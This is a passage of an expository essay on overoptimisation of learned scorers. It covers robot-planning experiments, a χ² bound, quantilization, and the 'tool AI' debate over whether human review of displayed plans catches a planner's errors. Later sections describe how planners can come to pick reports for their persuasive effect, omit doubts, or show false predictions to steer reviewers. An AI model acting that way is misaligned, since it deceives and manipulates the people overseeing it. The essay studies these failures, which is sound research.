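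The held-out test includes pairs of segments from very different episodes, some clean and some clumsy, which can be easy to tell apart. The planner's candidates, however, are all variations on one plan, so it must detect small differences to choose well.

The human labels contained little information about such small differences. Of the 300 drawer pairs, the labeller had called 55 too close to decide. Bakshi and Bose retrained the scorer on different versions of the data:

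- With all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs.
- With 55 random pairs removed and the rest in true order, it again succeeded in 6 of 10.
- With the 55 undecided pairs removed and the rest in true order, it never succeeded.

The second and third versions have the same number of correct labels, so the close pairs seem to matter more than the number of pairs. When a labeller honestly answers "can't tell" about a close pair, the planner loses information it needs, even though the labeller has made no mistake. Ten runs per version are too few to settle this. Even with perfect labels for all 300 pairs, four in ten runs failed.

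The failures took two forms. With synthetic labels on the drawer, the scorer's rating of the executed episode rose sharply while its true return fell. The arm lifted its hand into a part of the workspace that the training data never covered, and stayed there. This looks like extremal Goodhart. With human labels, and on the plate task, the scorer's rating of the executed episode fell as well. The arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the optimizer's curse repeated at every step. The planner selects a plan with a high predicted value, but that value is gone after it carries out one action. They present both explanations as interpretations of the results, not as proven mechanisms.

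Testing the scorer on the planner's candidates can still overestimate its accuracy if the test uses only situations that the cloned policy reaches. Hard search leads the robot to other situations, where the scorer ranked the candidates less accurately in every exploited case except HalfCheetah.

### How far the predicted gain can be wrong

A short proof limits how much a planner can lose by trusting its scores. Give each of N candidates a weight wᵢ, with the weights averaging 1. Equal weights mean no search, and choosing one candidate outright gives it weight N and all the others 0. The scorer's predicted gain from search is the weighted average score minus the plain average, (1/N) Σ (wᵢ − 1)Sᵢ. The true gain is the same sum with the true values Vᵢ. Since the error is eᵢ = Sᵢ − Vᵢ,

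predicted gain − true gain = (1/N) Σ (wᵢ − 1)(eᵢ − ē),

where ē is the average error. Subtracting ē changes nothing because the terms wᵢ − 1 add up to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Therefore

|predicted gain − true gain| ≤ σ · √χ², with χ² = (1/N) Σ (wᵢ − 1)².

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors across the candidates, and √χ² measures how far the planner's weights are from equal. Putting all the weight on the best of 256 candidates gives a distance of about 16, and splitting it equally among the best 64 gives about 1.7.

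An example with four candidates reaches the bound exactly. If the planner always picks the first, the weights are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and √χ² is √3. If the errors are 3, −1, −1 and −1, σ is also √3, so the bound is √3 × √3 = 3. The planner's pick is overestimated by 3 more than the average candidate.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) had already used χ² for language models, to bound how far a reward model's accuracy on one policy's answers carries over to another policy's. It also built a training method on that bound. Bakshi and Bose's bound is tighter because it falls to zero when the planner doesn't search.

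The gain that a planner can guarantee is the predicted gain minus σ√χ². The weights that make this largest are

wᵢ = max(0, (Sᵢ − c)/λ).

Candidates below a cutoff c get no weight, and each of the others gets weight in proportion to its margin above c. (Huang and colleagues derive their sampling method for language models from the same χ² penalty.) As λ falls, the weight concentrates on fewer candidates. Each further unit of distance then adds λ√χ² to the predicted gain and σ to the worst possible error. The added gain shrinks as the search gets harder while σ stays fixed, so the planner should stop when

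λ√χ² = σ.

The planner can calculate the left side from its own weights. At the start of the search, it equals the standard deviation of the scores, so if σ is at least that large, the planner can't guarantee any gain and should keep the weights equal. With the true values in suitable units, σ is √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the scores, where ρ is the correlation between scores and true values across the candidates. The planner can therefore guarantee some gain whenever ρ is positive, but when ρ is 0.07 the guaranteed gain is tiny, because σ is 99.8 percent of the scores' standard deviation.

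Hard search, by contrast, guarantees less and less as the number of candidates grows. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and σ is 0.2. The guaranteed gain from picking the top one is as follows:

| Candidates | Predicted gain | Worst possible error, 0.2 · √(N − 1) | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.99 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.32 | −3.08 |

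The worst error grows as the square root of the number of candidates, N, much faster than the predicted gain. As with best-of-N in language models, the error on the candidate the planner picks can be very large even when the typical error is small.

This is a worst case, and typical results can be much better. Bakshi and Bose tested the stopping rule at 2,042 states, giving it the true value of σ. It never lost, and it gained between 0.05 and 0.53 standard deviations of true return on average. Ordinary hard search gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings, but at its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations. A planner that makes 150 choices per episode has many chances to reach such a state.

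The guarantee also covers only the choice among candidates at each step. On the plate task, the gains from selection stayed positive over the episode, but the planner still did badly because good 20-step plans didn't produce a good episode.

Bakshi and Bose disclose that they used Claude, Anthropic's language model, for the literature search, experiment code, derivations and writing, and that they reviewed all of it. The central inequality has a three-line derivation that anyone can check, but the experiments are harder to check until Bakshi and Bose release the code, which they say they will do.

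### Remedies for a learned scorer

One way to limit the damage is to keep the planner's weights closer to equal. Bakshi and Bose plotted the true return against √KL, another measure of the distance between the planner's weights and equal ones. Picking the single best of 256 gives a distance of about 2.4. The returns on each task lay near a curve of the form ad − bd², where d is the distance. For the two walking robots, the curve peaked at a distance of around 1, and searching harder than that lowered the return. With 500 synthetic labels, even a little search lowered the return on the drawer and plate tasks. On the drawer task, a little search began to help at about 1,200 labels.

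The next table compares several remedies under the same conditions as the earlier table. The cautious ensemble averages the scores from five trained scorers and subtracts their disagreement, much like the penalties for uncertain world models. The calibrated rule uses an estimate of σ in the stopping rule.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
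| Hard search, no remedy | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| χ² weights | 364 | 303 | 480 | 211 | 448 |
| χ² weights, average of five scorers | 485 | 448 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |

At a fixed low temperature, χ² weights helped the arm little. At equal distances from the planner's starting point, they gave about the same returns as the exponential weights, so they help mainly when they keep the planner closer to that point. The cautious ensemble worked well on the drawer with synthetic labels, presumably because the five scorers gave different scores in the unfamiliar corner. It failed on the plate task and with human labels, where the scorers seem to have had the same errors. Across all the settings, the disagreement between their scores underestimated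 σ by a factor of up to 2.8.

The calibrated rule gets its estimate of σ from the candidates themselves. Someone ranks 100 pairs of them, and c is the share of pairs that the scorer puts in the same order. If scores and true values follow bell curves, then

ρ = sin(π(c − ½)).

Agreement on 75 of the 100 pairs gives ρ = 0.71. Agreement on 50 gives ρ = 0, and the planner then doesn't search. The share of pairs in agreement has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so 100 pairs are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.07 from zero.

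With this rule, all 50 runs succeeded in each of the three arm columns. The 852 in the human-label column matches uniform averaging because every set of 100 pairs led the planner not to search. The rule prevents the disasters, but in all three arm columns the robot would have done better running the cloned policy without a planner. Planning with a limited search was worthwhile mainly on Hopper. On the window task, where hard search helped, limiting the search lost some of the gain.

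Those 100 rankings used the true return, which nobody would have in practice. When the author who had labelled the drawer pairs ranked the candidates instead, the rule allowed too much search and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it opened in all 10. A labeller whose mistake went into the scorer's training data may repeat it when checking the scorer, which would make the scorer look more accurate than it is. Both people also marked about 70 percent of the candidate pairs as ties, so only the easy pairs counted. After a correction for ties, the drawer opened in all 10 runs with the first author's rankings.

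Collecting labels from the planner's own behaviour raised the return most. Bakshi and Bose trained a drawer scorer on 250 ordinary pairs, let the planner search with it, and spent the other 250 labels on the resulting episodes. Hard search then achieved a return of 834 instead of 504. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the return to 975, with success in all 10 runs. This was about as good as using 2,000 ordinary labels and better than the cloned policy. The labels were synthetic, so the test doesn't show whether people could judge such episodes equally well. On a physical robot, the planner would also have to make its mistakes before anyone could label them.

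### Best-of-N with robots

Robot developers increasingly use best-of-N too. A policy proposes actions, and a scorer called a verifier chooses which one to execute. Bakshi and Bose tried this with noisy copies of the cloned action. A single noisy action earned 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. When the verifier was trained on 500 synthetic pairs, the action it ranked highest out of 16 earned only 530 and 375. With 2,000 pairs, the verifier's choice beat a single noisy action at every N they tried.

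Researchers have reported clear gains in larger systems. In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) used OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. If a perfect verifier always picked the action closest to an expert's, sampling 10,000 actions would reduce the error by 59 percent. With a verifier they trained, OpenVLA succeeded in 47.5 percent of simulated trials, 9 points more than without it. On a physical robot with unfamiliar objects and instructions, the gain was 25 points, although each method was tested in only 40 trials.

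Kwok and colleagues also paired OpenVLA with an existing verifier called V-GPS, and the combination did worse in the simulated tasks than OpenVLA alone. So selection can help or hurt the same policy, depending on the verifier. Their own verifier learned from 20 million comparisons between actions sampled from a robot policy, similar to those it would later rank. This fits the drawer result, in which labels on the planner's own episodes helped more than other labels. However, the comparisons favored the action closer to an expert's, and that closeness is itself a proxy for completing the task.

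Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DIVER*, trained a verifier on the successes and failures of the robot policy itself. They gave extra weight to moments when the policy's sampled actions differ widely, such as just before a grasp. On a set of long simulated tasks, one policy's success rate rose with the number of candidates:

| Selection method | 1 candidate | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
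| Park and colleagues' verifier | 83.5% | 84.0% | 86.3% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Most typical action | 83.5% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 82.8% | 82.3% |

On a physical robot arm, choosing among 16 candidates raised success from 58.3 to 71.9 percent. These results count against any claim that selecting by a learned score is generally harmful. But the experiments tested at most 32 candidates, so they don't show whether performance falls with more. The rule that picks the most typical action performed slightly worse at the end than at the start, but the difference is too small to mean much.

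*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers, finds that verifiers tend to become less credible as their verdicts become easier to obtain and more frequent. It describes three ways to validate a verifier: how well it agrees with fixed labels, how good a policy trained on it is, and how it behaves when something searches for inputs it gets wrong. The drawer scorer with an accuracy of 0.88 did well on the first test and badly on the third.

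### Choosing at random from the top

Quantilization limits the search without requiring an estimate of σ. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *New paper* (2015) summarises her proposal. The planner starts from a trusted base distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary planner that takes the highest-scoring action.

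In the earlier example, one candidate in 1,000 is flawed, with a score of 10 and a true value of −5. All the flawed candidates fall within the top 1 percent, where they make up a tenth of the total, so a quantilizer with q = 1 percent picks a flawed one 10 percent of the time. Other values of q give these results:

| Top fraction q | Chance of a flawed choice | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.18 |
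| 2.5% | 4% | 1.40 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.22 |
| 0.2% | 50% | −1.3 |
| 0.1% | 100% | −5.0 |

Picking the single best of 1,000 candidates gave −2.3, and scoring more candidates made the result worse. Scoring more candidates does not affect a quantilizer, because q stays the same. Its distance √χ² from the base is √(1/q − 1), or about 10 when q is 1 percent.

In general, a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. So for any hidden harm that is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, which is 10 times for the top 10 percent and 100 times for the top 1 percent. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which actions cause it. Taylor also proved that quantilization gets the highest expected score of any method with this guarantee. A method that made some action more than 1/q times as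 likely would lose the guarantee, because all the hidden harm might come from that action.

A factor of 100 is reassuring only if the base is very safe. If a person causes a serious accident once in a million actions, the limit when picking at random from the top 1 percent is once in 10,000. If the person's rate is once in 100, the limit is 100 percent, which gives no protection. A reader of the blog post *when to use quantilization* compared the method to rewarding teachers for passing a threshold on test scores instead of for the highest score. The post's author replied that this works best when the group contains a fixed, limited amount of "counterfeit performance". If every teacher already teaches to the test, picking at random from the best-scoring ones doesn't help.

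Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. Suppose a planner makes 20 choices in a row, each from the top 10 percent. If the costs of the choices add up, the total is still at most 10 times the base's. But if some harm comes only from a particular combination of choices, as when 20 small trades together crash a market, that combination can become up to 10^20 times as likely. Ranking whole sequences of actions would bring the factor back to 10, but the planner would then have to sample and score complete sequences. MIRI acknowledges this weakness. It also acknowledges that the guarantee is weak when ordinary actions already tend to have very good or very bad effects, because the base's expected cost is then large, even if equally large benefits normally offset it.

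Those unexpected benefits matter because the guarantee assumes that hidden effects can only make an action worse than its score. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or choosing the top-scoring action. Carey also shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only pure imitation has any guarantee, because a quantilizer might drop the actions whose hidden benefits made the base distribution acceptable.

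*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent whose observed rewards are sometimes false. Suppose an agent chooses at random among 100 states with observed rewards of at least 0.9, and at most 5 of those rewards are false. Its average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855, whereas an agent that always goes to the state with the highest observed reward may get no true reward. The bound becomes weak, according to the paper, when the agent has to spend most of its time travelling between such states.

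Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot was scored on how far it leaned forward, and a planner that maximised this score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers learned from human play, imitating only the best-scoring part of it. They beat the maximising agents in all three tasks. On the hopping task, they also did much better than plain imitation of all the human play, but only when they used the top 1 percent. On the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task that met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee. However, the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, and the experiment used networks that had learned to approximate one from 380 recorded games.

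## Why does showing the plan not remove the error?

Quantilization and the stopping rules change which action the planner selects. Karnofsky's 2012 proposal leaves the selection unchanged but has a person review the action before it is carried out. Yudkowsky wrote in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that he had thought a good deal about what human approval of a machine's suggestion adds, and how much, but hadn't made much progress on stating this precisely. A simple model of the reviewer gives part of the answer.

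### The case for display

Karnofsky bases his case on the claim that a program that only scores and displays actions has no reason to deceive its user. He called it a category error to say such a tool wants anything. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he contrasts it with an "oracle" in a box, an AI with its own goals that people try to confine. He saw nothing to confine in a tool because it has no such goals.

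One of his examples was Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* on television. On the show it spoke its answer, but it can instead list its top answers with a score for each, so that a person can choose.

Tallinn had raised the familiar worry that a machine can fulfil a wish to the letter with terrible results, because the wish leaves so much unsaid. In Karnofsky and Tallinn's emails, Karnofsky accepted this for a machine designed to bring about an outcome, but said that his was designed only to report, so if it printed bad instructions, nothing would have happened yet.

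He also thought that display would make AI development safer. In the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, he outlined a procedure based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which is far too demanding for any real computer:

1. Write a program that computes the best policy, prints it in readable form by a fixed procedure, and answers questions about its effects. Give the program no means of carrying the policy out.
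2. If the policy looks destructive, adjust the program, for instance its utility function, and run it again.
3. Once the policy looks safe and desirable, have people carry it out by other means.
4. Repeat until the program reliably produces good policies, and then consider automating more.

Developers could then learn from experiments. The alternative, as he saw it, was to work out a theory of safe AI before anyone had a working system to test it on.

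### What a reviewer can stop

*Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) describes a case where showing the plan clearly works. Someone asks a very capable planner to prevent human suffering, and it finds two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases. An agent might carry out the first, but a person who reads both will choose the second. Even a list with no acceptable plans is useful, because the designers can see from it that they specified the goal badly and try again.

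Showing plans to users also stops some that they approve on first reading. Armstrong points out that if a plan kills people one at a time under a harmless description, its users would become suspicious after the first deaths and stop.

What the reviewer adds in such cases is her own values. The planner judged the predicted outcome by its utility function U, and she judges it by W, the standard that the designers meant. If the report shows her the whole predicted outcome p(a), the only error left in her judgement is

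W(p(a)) − W(r(a)),

which is the damage from a wrong prediction. A bad utility function can still put a bad plan at the top of the list, but it can't by itself get the plan accepted. The driver with the caravan would turn down the single-track lane if the display showed her how narrow it was.

For the collapsed bridge, the same formula gives −12 − (−40) = 28, which is the whole of the original error. The planner was choosing the fastest route, which is also what the driver wanted, so replacing its values with hers does not reduce the error. She would reject the bridge only if she knew something about it that was missing from the map, as the Hickory resident who wrote to Google did.

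### The selection is already over

A tool that shows its plan and an agent that carries it out run the same program until the last step. By then, the planner has already chosen the plan with the highest score, which includes any overestimate that helped it win. In the earlier example with ten equally fast routes, the predicted travel time is about six minutes too short whether a driver reads it or a driverless car acts on it.

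The displayed predictions come from the same function that made the mistake, so they provide no independent evidence that could expose the overestimate. When a world model wrongly predicts that a robot arm will open a door, the display shows an open door. Karnofsky's AIXI program would let the user ask about the policy's effect on anything she liked, but it would answer using the same probabilities that had selected the policy. Such questions are still worth asking because they may reveal an inconsistency, such as a journey time that requires driving at 200 kilometres an hour. They will not reveal a mistake that is consistent across all the answers.

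Showing the other actions that scored well, as Karnofsky also wanted, doesn't remove the error, because those actions are chosen by the same scores. In the earlier example, where one candidate in 1,000 is flawed, a planner that compares 10,000 candidates finds about ten flawed ones, and all of them rank above the best sound one. Armstrong expected the request to prevent suffering to produce a similar list, with many plans for killing everyone by different methods, then many for lobotomising everyone, and perhaps none of the good solutions.

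A careful reviewer of the 10,000 candidates might notice that the scores drop from 10 to about 5.4 after the flawed plans, and wonder why. The gap exists because every flaw in the example adds the same number of points. Real errors vary in size, so a real list may have no visible gap.

### Effects that the report omits

The reviewer can apply her own values only to what the report mentions. Yudkowsky's example is a plan that frees up a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collection. If the designers forgot about music when they wrote the utility function, they may also have forgotten it when they decided which effects the program should report. They could have it report every change to any file, but the report would then include changes to the program's own working files. Every action has far too many consequences for anyone to read. To pick out the ones that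 matter, the program needs an accurate description of what people value, and the utility function was wrong because the designers' description left something out.

Yudkowsky also stated this as a condition on the report's language, which must not describe two outcomes in the same words if people value them very differently. Two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house may both be described as "grandmother safe" although only one saves her music collection. A reviewer who sees only those words has to treat the plans alike, just as the planner guarding the diamond had to treat a diamond and a photograph of one alike.

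For larger plans the reviewer depends even more on the description. Armstrong expects the most efficient plan for an ambitious request to look like a set of small steps, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and sending an email to a politician. Nobody could tell from the steps alone what they would achieve together, so a program has to summarise them, and he concludes that the summary is nearly the whole problem. The rules for a good summary then matter as much as the utility function would in an agent.

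Designers can't use the display method to choose those rules either. If a program shows people five summaries of a plan so that they can pick the best, they can't tell which is accurate unless they already understand the plan. Designers can train the program on toy problems, where people do understand the plans, and spot-check its later work. Armstrong grants that spot checks are better than nothing but doubts they would give much security for plans that affect the future of the whole species.

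Karnofsky had hoped to avoid this difficulty with a fixed printing procedure that doesn't optimise anything. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI has nothing suitable to print. It predicts its sensory data by combining a vast range of computer programs, and nobody knows what the quantities inside those programs stand for. Its plans are just sequences of output signals. Another commenter thought he was too pessimistic, because people could sample and read the futures that AIXI predicts. Given all of Wikipedia as input, for example, AIXI could print likely future versions of it. These would be readable, but they would still be AIXI's predictions, and they would include only the effects that Wikipedia's editors were likely to notice.

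Karnofsky replied that ordinary software has repeatedly dealt with such problems. Google Maps works from limited inputs, and a printout of its calculations would mean nothing to him, but the route on the map lets him understand what it recommends and why. Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain. The winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like, blended 107 algorithms, and he said its individual recommendations would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky suspected that the team had good interfaces for explaining them, though he called this an intuition.

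Another commenter explained why route maps are an easy case. People designed Google Maps to solve one kind of problem, and they knew in advance that a line on a map shows the answer well. A general-purpose planner would have to work out for itself what to show people about a plan unlike any they had seen. If it chose what to show using a poor standard of usefulness, the explanation would have the same flaw.

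### Plans that nobody can check by reading

Even a complete and accurate report may not help the reviewer. Yudkowsky imagines asking Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, why it recommends moving a pawn. The full answer would be a tree of billions of possible continuations, each ending in a position that the program has rated by formula. He also imagines a planner that recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. He wrote in 2012 that people then had no way to verify for themselves that the protein would fold into the predicted shape.

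That part of the example is out of date. Programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now predict the folded shape of many proteins from their sequences, often almost as accurately as a laboratory measurement, and give a confidence estimate for each part of the structure. A reviewer can run such a program on the recommended sequence, and a laboratory can make the protein and measure its shape. But if the planner chose the sequence by its AlphaFold prediction, running AlphaFold again adds no evidence. A correct shape also doesn't show that the protein cures anything. Showing that takes experiments on cells and animals, then trials in patients. The reviewer has to test the plan to learn any of this, because reading it more closely would not help.

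Yudkowsky expects that after a dozen answers they had to take on faith, the users would add a requirement that plans be understandable. The planner would then need a way to measure understandability. The users want to understand a plan well enough to foresee its real consequences. A program can measure only proxies for that understanding, such as the length of the explanation or the share of readers who say they follow it, and a planner that selects for these can go wrong as it can with any other proxy.

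Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are simple plans. The other 990 are complicated, but 20 of them have explanations that happen to leave the complication out. A filter that keeps only plans with simple explanations will keep 30, and two thirds of those will be misleading. If complicated plans also tend to score higher, the winner is even more likely to be misleading. The filter also throws out the other 970 plans, which may include the best one. A chess program restricted to moves that an average club player could follow would lose games it could have won.

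(If the planner instead predicts how readers will react to each explanation and scores the reactions, it starts to choose reports for their effect on the reader, which is a different and more serious problem.)

### A reviewer who catches four flawed plans in five

The example with one flawed candidate in 1,000 shows how much a fallible reviewer helps. As before, a flawed candidate is worth −5 and ranks first whenever the planner considers one. Suppose the reviewer rejects flawed plans 80 percent of the time and accepts every sound one. If the reviewer rejects a plan, nothing happens, which is worth 0. When a flawed plan ranks first, the average result is then 0.2 × −5 = −1, compared with −5 without the reviewer.

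With 1,000 candidates, the expected value is 0.37 × 2.29 + 0.63 × (−1), or about 0.2. The other rows follow in the same way:

| Candidates compared | Average value if the planner acts | Average value with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | −2.3 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The reviewer improves the result in every row, and at 1,000 candidates she turns a harmful planner into a slightly useful one. She also raises the best number of candidates from about 40 to just under 100. Beyond that, adding candidates still lowers the value, which drops below zero at around 1,200.

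The result depends heavily on the assumption that she catches 80 percent of flawed plans. With 1,000 candidates, she has to catch about 73 percent of the flawed ones for the arrangement to beat doing nothing. If she catches half, the average value is −0.7. If she catches 80 percent but also wrongly rejects one sound plan in five, the average is about 0.04.

The reviewer's catch rate may also change with experience. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people check such a system's answers less as they use and trust it more. Checking less would be reasonable if the planner erred at random, but flawed plans become common as it compares more candidates. A reviewer who learned to trust the planner when it compared 10 candidates will be badly prepared when it compares 1,000.

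In the last row of the table, with 10,000 candidates, a flawed plan almost always comes first, so even a perfect reviewer, who rejects every flawed plan, ends up with 0. To get any benefit from the planner, she has to ask it for another plan.

### Asking again

Karnofsky counted the freedom to ask again among the strengths of a tool. Suppose ten flawed plans head the list, the planner offers them one at a time, and the reviewer keeps asking until she accepts something. She reaches the best sound plan, worth about 2.7, only if she rejects all ten flawed ones. If her verdicts are independent, the chance of that is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. She accepts a flawed plan the other 89 percent of the time:

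1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

The average value is 0.11 × 2.7 + 0.89 × (−5), about −4.2. A reviewer who gave up after one rejection would have averaged −1. The persistent reviewer judges each plan just as well but does worse because she keeps asking for plans until she accepts one. Asking again therefore selects for errors in her judgment, much as comparing more candidates selects for errors in the score. This can happen without any intent to deceive her, as long as the program keeps supplying plans.

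A better reviewer only postpones the problem. If she catches 99 percent of flawed plans and reviews ten of them, the chance that she accepts at least one is about 10 percent. But a planner that compares 100,000 candidates will have about 100 flawed plans at the top of its list, and if she reviews all of those, the chance rises to 63 percent.

The chance of accepting a flawed plan depends heavily on whether the reviewer's mistakes are independent. If each reviewer either always recognises the flaw or always misses it, that chance stays at 20 percent however long the list is. Actual reviewers are probably somewhere in between. They learn from the plans they reject, but the flawed plans may differ, and some will be more convincing than others.

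The reviewer does best if she can say what was wrong. Suppose after her first rejection she adds a constraint that removes all the plans with that flaw. She still accepts the first flawed plan 20 percent of the time, but otherwise she gets the best sound plan, and the average value rises to about 1.2. Karnofsky had this use of constraints in mind, and it's much better than asking for the next plan. But she has to identify the flaw and describe it generally enough to cover all ten plans, because if she only forbids the plan in front of her, the next flawed one takes its place.

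Karnofsky's AIXI procedure includes the same kind of loop, in which the developers keep adjusting the program until the policy "appears safe and desirable". An adjustment helps if it fixes the cause of a bad policy. But if the developers don't know the cause, each adjustment may just produce another policy to judge, and they stop at the first one that looks good to them.

### When display is enough

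In 2012, Yudkowsky's critics objected that his argument may apply only to some tools. He had written that a planner that could beat humanity's best solutions to the Rubik's Cube would have to do original research in computer science and write its own code. Google Maps does neither, but people still find it useful. Perhaps he had shown that the most powerful tools are dangerous and then generalized to tools as a whole.

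Other commenters gave reasons why narrow tools tend to behave well. A route planner's designers understand the road network it searches and can test it on many journeys before anyone relies on it. When it fails, the driver usually only gets lost. A reader of Armstrong's post gave the spam filter as another example. The weight a filter gives each word means little to a person, but its designers know how the method works and what to adjust when it fails. Another reader answered that more accurate filters often use rules too complicated for anyone to interpret. Still, a user can open the message and see whether it is spam.

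These objections are right about narrow tools, although Goodhart failure occurs there too, as the bridge in Hickory shows. They give little support to the 2011 proposal, because Karnofsky told Tallinn that he didn't think of his system as necessarily narrow. He thought it could easily be intelligent enough to cure every disease and to create all-powerful weapons. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) later described another route to broad ability, in which a comprehensive range of AI services replaces a single agent that pursues a utility function. Each service might be narrow enough to test. But a service that picks its output by score still favours outputs whose scores are overestimates, and its output may be the next service's data.

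The reviewer can check a plan most reliably when she can test it without relying on the planner's predictions. Anyone can check a proposed solution to a Rubik's Cube by turning the faces. One of Armstrong's readers suggested a planner that receives only a set of axioms and a mathematical statement, and searches for a proof or a disproof. A simple program can check each step of a formal proof, so an invalid proof will fail however long the planner searches and however well the proof scores. The test covers only the property being checked, so a solution can pass and still be longer than necessary.

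Most practical plans have no such test, so whether showing the plan helps depends on several weaker conditions. The domain should be small enough for the report to cover everything people care about. Harm should show early and be reversible, so that someone can stop a bad plan before it does much lasting damage. If the reviewer intends to ask for more plans, the number of flawed plans she will see, multiplied by the share she misses, should be well below 1. In the example it was 10 × 0.2 = 2. Strength on one condition can make up for weakness on another. A driver in a familiar town can safely follow a poorly tested route planner, since she will notice a wrong turn and can go back. A government that asks a planner how to restructure its economy meets none of the conditions.

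In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), a post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky recalled guessing that AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying about the values of advanced AI, and thinking that the difference between tools and agents was a likely one. He changed his view of what experts believed after he got to know the field better. That leaves open how much safer a planner becomes when it shows its plan.

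### Pressure to remove the reviewer

Tallinn and Gwern make a separate claim, that people will tend to turn display-only systems into ones that act. Tallinn called such a system inherently unstable, because anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program that queries it for the best action, carries that action out and repeats. His example was a program that keeps querying the system for which data to send over the internet to minimise atmospheric oxygen. He added that competing groups would be under pressure to cut the time their systems spend waiting for a person. Gwern makes the economic case with Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest step limits the speed of the whole process. If a human check takes half of each decision's time, speeding up the rest can at most double the overall speed. In chess played by teams of people and computers, Gwern writes, grandmasters at first chose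 most of the moves, later players picked among the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games. Yudkowsky pointed out that much software already acts without human approval, such as the programs that control factory robots and adjust a car's fuel mixture. Karnofsky conceded that a master program would probably be easy to add, but expected people to connect one only when they were very confident that it was safe. He argued that anyone reckless enough to do so earlier to gain power would also ignore safety research, so the remedy is security measures that stop such people.

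## What if the report itself changes the outcome?

Karnofsky's 2011 program scores actions, not the report that describes them. The plan it displays may still have ranked first because its utility was overestimated, but nothing in the program favours a persuasive report over a dull one. Karnofsky was right about the program as he wrote it, but several ordinary design choices would make it favour persuasive reports.

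### How a planner comes to select its reports

One such choice is to include the reader's response in the prediction. The estimate for the A9 diversion left out the drivers who would follow the advice. An obvious fix is to predict what happens when the app displays a route, rather than when one car drives it. Each route's score then depends on how people react to seeing it.

Suppose plan A is worth 8 if people carry it out, but only 30 percent of reviewers would accept it. Plan B is worth 5, and 90 percent would accept it. A planner that scores the outcome of carrying out each plan displays A. A planner that scores the outcome of displaying each plan gives A 2.4 and B 4.5, so it displays B. The second planner also favours plans that reviewers accept because they misunderstand them. A fixed printing procedure doesn't prevent this, because each plan has its own printout, so choosing a plan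 also means choosing what reviewers see.

Developers can also let the program write several explanations of the chosen plan and pick one using a separate objective. Or they can train the system on whether users accept its advice. If users accept 60 percent of reports that mention doubts and 80 percent of those that don't, this training teaches the system to leave doubts out, even if the finished program never predicts a reader's response. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots on people's ratings, rewards outputs for their effect on the evaluators.

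### Three objectives for an explanation

To choose its explanations, a program needs something to maximise. Yudkowsky considered three candidates in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*.

The most natural objective is the accuracy of the user's beliefs about what will happen. But a program can make beliefs match reality by changing either one. Yudkowsky gives an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that he will die soon and that this forecast is almost certainly right. He believes it and, in despair, ends his life. The forecast has come true, the disease is gone and the cure cost nothing, so the report scores perfectly on both accuracy and cost. This can happen without the program having any preference for his death, because its utility function left out the value of his life and the accuracy objective allowed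 a report that made itself true.

The objective could instead be how good the result is. The program would then display a false prediction whenever doing so led the user to do what the utility function ranks highest. A patient who would refuse an operation with a 2 percent risk of paralysis might read that there is no risk. This also undoes the main benefit of having a reviewer, which is to catch errors in the utility function, because that function now determines what she reads.

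The last candidate is the user's happiness. Yudkowsky expected a program with this objective to end up persuading people to take drugs.

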